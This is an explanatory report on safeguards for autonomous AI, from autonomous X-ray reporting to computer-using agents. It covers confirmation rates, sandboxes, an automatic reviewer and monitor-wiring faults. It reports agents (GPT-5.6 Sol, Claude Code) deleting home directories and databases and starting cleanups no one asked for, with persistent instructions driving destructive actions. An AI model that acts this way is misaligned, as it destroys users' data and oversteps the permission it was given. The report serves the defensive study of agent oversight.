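ChestLink received a European CE certificate in 2022 as a Class IIb medical device, the second-highest of four risk classes. Oxipit describes it as the first approved imaging product to make a diagnostic evaluation without a radiologist. The approved use covers only films with no abnormalities. If the software detects pneumonia, it can't issue the diagnosis alone, however high its confidence. The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and still lists the product with this certification.

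A CE certificate allows a company to sell a device, but other laws can require a person to sign the report. UK radiation regulations require the final signatory to be a human operator, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. UK data-protection law may also give patients the right to opt out of a diagnosis made solely by software. The Moscow team says Russian rules need to change before hospitals can use its method without a radiologist.

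US regulators have so far kept a physician in the process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears products such as Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which highlights possible findings for the physician reading the film (AuntMinnie, *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*). In June 2026, it gave a "breakthrough" designation to a tool from Aidoc (2026) that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale. That month, Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) noted that the FDA had authorised no such tools, although some practices were using them in approved research. In November, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* still described its models as investigational, with radiologists reviewing, editing and signing each draft.

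The drafting tools cover much more than ChestLink because they describe disease as well as its absence, and they rely on a radiologist to catch the errors. Aidoc itself lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, among the known risks. Drivers who supervise a capable self-driving car become complacent in a similar way.

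## Agents that operate a computer: confirmations, permissions and reversible actions

A radiologist can correct a drafted report before anyone acts on it, but a software agent that operates a computer can send an email, place an order or delete a file without anyone reviewing the action first. Its designers can train it to ask a person before taking important actions, or restrict its permissions on the computer.

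### From a screenshot to a click

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), it operates the browser through the screen, cursor and keyboard, much as a person would. Suppose a user asks it to buy a pair of shoes. The model receives a screenshot of the shop's page and, without a procedure written for that shop, outputs an action, such as a click at a certain position or text to type. The browser carries out the action, the model receives a new screenshot, and this repeats until the order is complete.

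The agent's decision scope is therefore whatever the logged-in account can do. A website checks whether the account may delete a message, but it generally can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the owner's. ChestLink can only report a film as normal or pass it on, while an agent logged in to someone's email can write to anyone in the address book.

Working from screenshots also causes reading errors. Operator often misread random-looking strings, such as API keys, because it almost always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. In one test, it created a Bitcoin wallet in 10 per cent of attempts, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

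### Thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other 5 to be irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe:

- The agent sent an email to the wrong person.
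- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item in a food delivery.

This count is more informative than a plain failure rate, but the sample is small. Five serious errors in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The group also ranges from annoying errors, such as a wrong dinner, to ones that can be dangerous, such as a missed dose.

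OpenAI's main response was to train the agent to ask for confirmation before it finalises an action that affects the outside world. If a user tells Operator to delete every email under a certain label, it selects the emails and then asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. If that applies equally to all kinds of error, the rate of serious errors falls from 5 in 100 tasks to about 1 in 200.

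A confirmation only helps if the user can recognise the mistake. Someone who knows two people called J. Smith may approve an email to the wrong one. If the agent has misread the date on a prescription, the user has to check the prescription to find out.

### How often the agent asks

OpenAI measured how reliably Operator prompts the user for confirmation on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The first version did so in 92 per cent of the cases that called for it. In May, OpenAI (2025) reported 94 per cent for a version based on its o3 model, which prompted for confirmation on every financial transaction in the test.

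ChatGPT agent followed in July. It adds a terminal for typed commands and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives its confirmation rate as 91.0 per cent, which looks like a step backwards until one compares the figures it gives for the older systems:

| System | Rate when released | Rate in the ChatGPT agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version | 92% | 90.8% |
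| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Both Operator versions score lower in the later card, so the scores of 94 and 91 per cent are not directly comparable. OpenAI also says the 91.0 per cent is an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test. For the most critical actions, the agent asked for confirmation in 100 per cent of financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and in 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages, so most of the misses were in less serious actions.

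These rates ignore unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent and be useless.

OpenAI also trains its agents to refuse some tasks outright, such as transferring money between accounts. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the o3 version of Operator. Training alone evidently doesn't block every prohibited task, although a request the agent fails to refuse may still trigger a confirmation. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Like a driver monitor, watch mode can detect a user's presence more easily than their attention.

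### What a 6 per cent miss rate lets through

An agent that asks for confirmation before 94 per cent of its consequential actions takes 60 of every 1,000 without asking. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake, based on the rate of 5 in 100 from OpenAI's first test, which counted tasks rather than actions. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 3 of them are among the 60 actions taken without asking. The user is asked about the other 47 and, if they catch nine out of ten, misses about 5, so about 8 serious mistakes get through in total.

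An agent that always asked would reduce the total only to 5. If the user became careless and caught half of the mistakes, the total would rise to about 27. At these rates, the user's attention matters much more than getting the agent to ask in the last 6% of cases.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to skip asking for confirmation when it is making a mistake. But if it misreads a "Send" button as "Save draft", it sends an unfinished email without asking, because saving a draft needs no confirmation. The same misreading causes both the error and the failure to ask, so this is another common-cause failure. In the worst case, all 50 mistakes could be among the 60 unconfirmed actions.

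### Approval fatigue

Some of the best figures on approvals come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works mainly by running typed commands. By default, it runs in a sandbox, a boundary that the computer enforces around a program. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit files in one chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything else, including most network access.

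*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the burden of asking users to approve actions with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer later judged that 7 of the 720 should not go ahead, so a person would have had to read about 100 harmless requests for each one worth stopping.

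Users sometimes weaken the protection that confirmations and sandboxes provide. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users approve commands they don't fully understand, and that others switch to "full access", which removes the sandbox. A sizable minority of internal users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data, that rule permits almost anything. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a user who turned on full access because the sandbox kept interfering with file creation, and who then lost about 240 GB of data.

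OpenAI uses a separate AI model to handle most of the approvals. When Codex requests permission to leave the sandbox, this model decides based on the user's intentions, the context, the security policy and the likely effects of the command. It approves about 99 per cent of requests. In the example, it rejected 7 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases, and the other 3 went to the user.

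The reviewer blocked 90.3 per cent of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by transferring data unintentionally or doing something irreversible. If it did equally well in real use and all 7 rejections were justified, it would miss slightly less than one harmful action per 10,000 actions. A tired person who clicks "yes" 720 times would probably miss more, but Trębacz and colleagues do not measure how many a person would catch. They also warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

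### Limits outside the model

Other safeguards hold even if the agent has completely misunderstood its task, like the fixed command limits in openpilot:

- **File access.** OpenAI's *Codex Manual* names three settings for Codex: "read-only", "workspace-write" and "danger-full-access". With the middle one, the agent can change files only in permitted folders.
- **Credentials.** A company can give the agent a database login that can read records but not change or delete them.
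- **Spending.** A payment card with a total limit of £100 caps the loss at £100. A limit of £100 per purchase is much weaker, because ten mistaken purchases could cost £1,000.
- **Websites.** OpenAI blocks Operator from some sites. At launch, it restricted network requests from ChatGPT agent's terminal to downloading images and certain datasets.
- **Snapshots.** If a computer saves a copy of its files every hour, a mistaken deletion costs at most an hour's work, provided that the agent's account can't delete the copies too.

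Each limit also blocks some useful work. An agent with a read-only login can find a customer's wrong address but can't correct it. The limits can also leave gaps. A read-only database login doesn't stop the agent from pasting a salary table into an email if it also has access to an email account.

### How GPT-5.6 deleted home directories

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and within days several people reported that Sol, the flagship version, had destroyed their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three cases. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests", which clear the tables they work on. Joey Kudish's agent finished its task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't asked for.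 It gave a helper agent a wrong or incomplete file path, and the helper began deleting files from his home directory, which holds a user's personal files.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the most common cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). On Macs and Linux computers, programs look up the location of the home directory in a variable called HOME. The model tried to change this variable to define a temporary directory, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory. One way this can happen is as follows:

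1. The agent wants to test a program without touching the user's real settings. For that one command, it sets HOME to a temporary folder, /tmp/test.
2. The program runs and saves its files in /tmp/test.
3. The agent cleans up with the command `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes whatever folder HOME refers to. But the change in step 1 applied to only one command, so HOME again refers to the user's real home directory.

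The `rm -rf` command deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. The third command would be harmless if the temporary setting of HOME were still in force, but its text would be the same. A person or a reviewing model therefore can't judge the command without knowing what HOME refers to when it runs.

Other companies' agents make similar mistakes. In December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of what was on a user's Mac. In the log quoted by Willison (2025), the agent listed three project folders for deletion and added `~/`, shorthand for the home directory.

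A narrower permission would have prevented most of this damage. If Codex had been allowed to write only to one project folder, the computer would have blocked it from deleting anything else in the home directory. The agent might still have wiped the project, but programmers often keep another copy of their code. In Lemos's case a folder limit might not have been enough, because databases often run on a different machine. Codex's default ban on network access would have blocked the connection to such a machine. If the project needed that connection, a login without permission to delete would still have protected the database.

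Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, claims that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. OpenAI's Sottiaux was more cautious, saying that deletions "most commonly" occurred with full access on and both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer off, which allows for exceptions.

OpenAI acknowledged that the deletions shouldn't have happened, even in full-access mode. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company first changed its documentation to steer developers towards safer modes and promised more safeguards. By August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had removed a way of accidentally switching on full access. An anonymous news digest, Daily News' *OpenAI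 Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI told the agent not to reuse system variables such as HOME and gave the model more safety training.

The target check is the most useful of these changes because it addresses the exact error and doesn't rely on the model to notice it. But a check on deletion commands may miss a Python program that deletes files, or a command that overwrites them with empty ones. A sandbox covers more because it blocks any program from changing anything outside the permitted folder.

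An agent's instructions can also make such errors more likely. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, the model can look for alternatives and take destructive actions when it should ask the user, and that telling it to be especially persistent makes this worse. Adding an instruction such as "don't give up until the job is done" may therefore help the agent finish more tasks but also lead it to delete more files.

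A simple task can come with far more permission than it needs. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a more recent complaint that nobody has independently confirmed, lasertiger describes asking a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, to restart a server. They say the agent instead wrecked systemd, the software that starts and manages the server's other programs, at a cost of more than $10,000. Restarting a server normally requires administrator rights, which usually also allow a user to change or delete anything on it. But an administrator can set up a Linux account that can run the restart command and no other privileged command.

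### What an undo can and can't repair

OpenAI's January 2025 test sorted errors partly by how easily a user could reverse them. This is a practical way to grade severity because a tester can try to undo an error and time how long it takes. It works well for a changed setting or an item in a shopping basket. It can also help decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. An agent can rename a file without asking if the old name is easy to restore, but it should check before deleting the only copy.

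Whether an action can be reversed depends on the computer it runs on as well as the action itself. Kudish recovered from his agent's deletions because he had backups. Without them, the same command would have destroyed the files permanently. An agent therefore can't predict how serious a deletion will be from the command alone. A developer can make deletions less serious without changing the agent, by setting up backups.

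Whether an action can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. Correcting the date of a medication reminder takes seconds, but it only helps if someone does it before the patient misses the dose. Delay can also make a database harder to restore. Suppose the last snapshot is from 2 a.m., the agent deletes some records at 2 p.m., and a member of staff notices at 4 p.m. Restoring the snapshot also removes 14 hours of correct orders, which someone then has to recover or re-enter. A bulk change may also erase the information needed to undo it. Putting a label back on an email takes one click, but if the agent has removed it from 4,000 emails, the user may no longer know which ones had it.

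Sent messages and data leaks are harder still to undo. Deleting a sent email from the sender's mailbox doesn't delete the recipient's copy, and a recipient who has read it will still know what it said, even after an apology. A short delay before sending can help by giving the user time to cancel. After a leak, the owner can change an exposed password but not an exposed medical diagnosis. A read-only agent can't damage files, but it can still leak data if it has any way to pass on what it reads.

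An irreversible error can also be trivial. A mistaken dinner order cannot be undone once the food arrives, but it matters much less than a large payment to the wrong account, which a bank might recover. A useful grade therefore has to include both the size of the harm and the difficulty of the repair.

OpenAI used a different scale for GPT-5.6, based on what users would object to. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* explains that "severity level 3" covers actions that users would not expect and would find unacceptable, such as deleting data without approval or sending sensitive information to unauthorised services. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. This scale can include leaks that cannot be undone, but it puts the loss of one unimportant file in the same class as the loss of a whole home directory.

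### Monitors that run without effect

A working monitor can still fail to stop an action if the information it needs never reaches it, or if its warning never reaches the component that blocks actions. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, October 2026) confirmed 18 such faults in 11 software projects used to build or test AI applications and agents.

In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking a model's output, a detector found forbidden text and returned a positive result, but the software did not connect that result to the decision to block. The output went through, and a better detector would not have prevented this.

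Liao groups the faults by where the connection broke:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The relevant data was in a place the monitor didn't read | 5 |
| The monitor's result didn't lead to the right action | 5 |
| The monitor relied on the wrong one of several descriptions of the same event | 4 |
| The software had gained a new type of input or output that the monitor didn't cover | 4 |

The problem in the third row can affect an agent directly. A message may contain harmless text along with a separate instruction to run a tool, and a monitor that checks only the text will approve it. In 3 of the 18 cases, the software continued when it should have stopped, for example to let a person decide, so a confirmation can be missing even when the model requested one.

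To confirm each fault, Liao planted a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, only where the fault was suspected. The faulty version had to miss the marker and the repaired version had to catch it. Ordinary functional tests are a poor substitute for this check. In five of the cases, Liao ran them on the faulty software and it passed, because the application itself still worked.

These comparisons show that a repair fixed a fault, but not that an earlier update had broken a working monitor. Liao found no case with evidence that a monitor had worked, been broken by an update and then been repaired. In 8 of the 18 cases, developers had added support for a new form of data that an existing safety rule should have covered but didn't. The study does not estimate how common such faults are, because Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce. A random batch of 55 software changes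 contained none.

The method takes little enough effort to repeat after every update. A developer could put a dummy folder outside an agent's permitted area, tell the agent to delete it, and check that the folder is still there. This tests the whole path from the command to the block, including any part the update changed.
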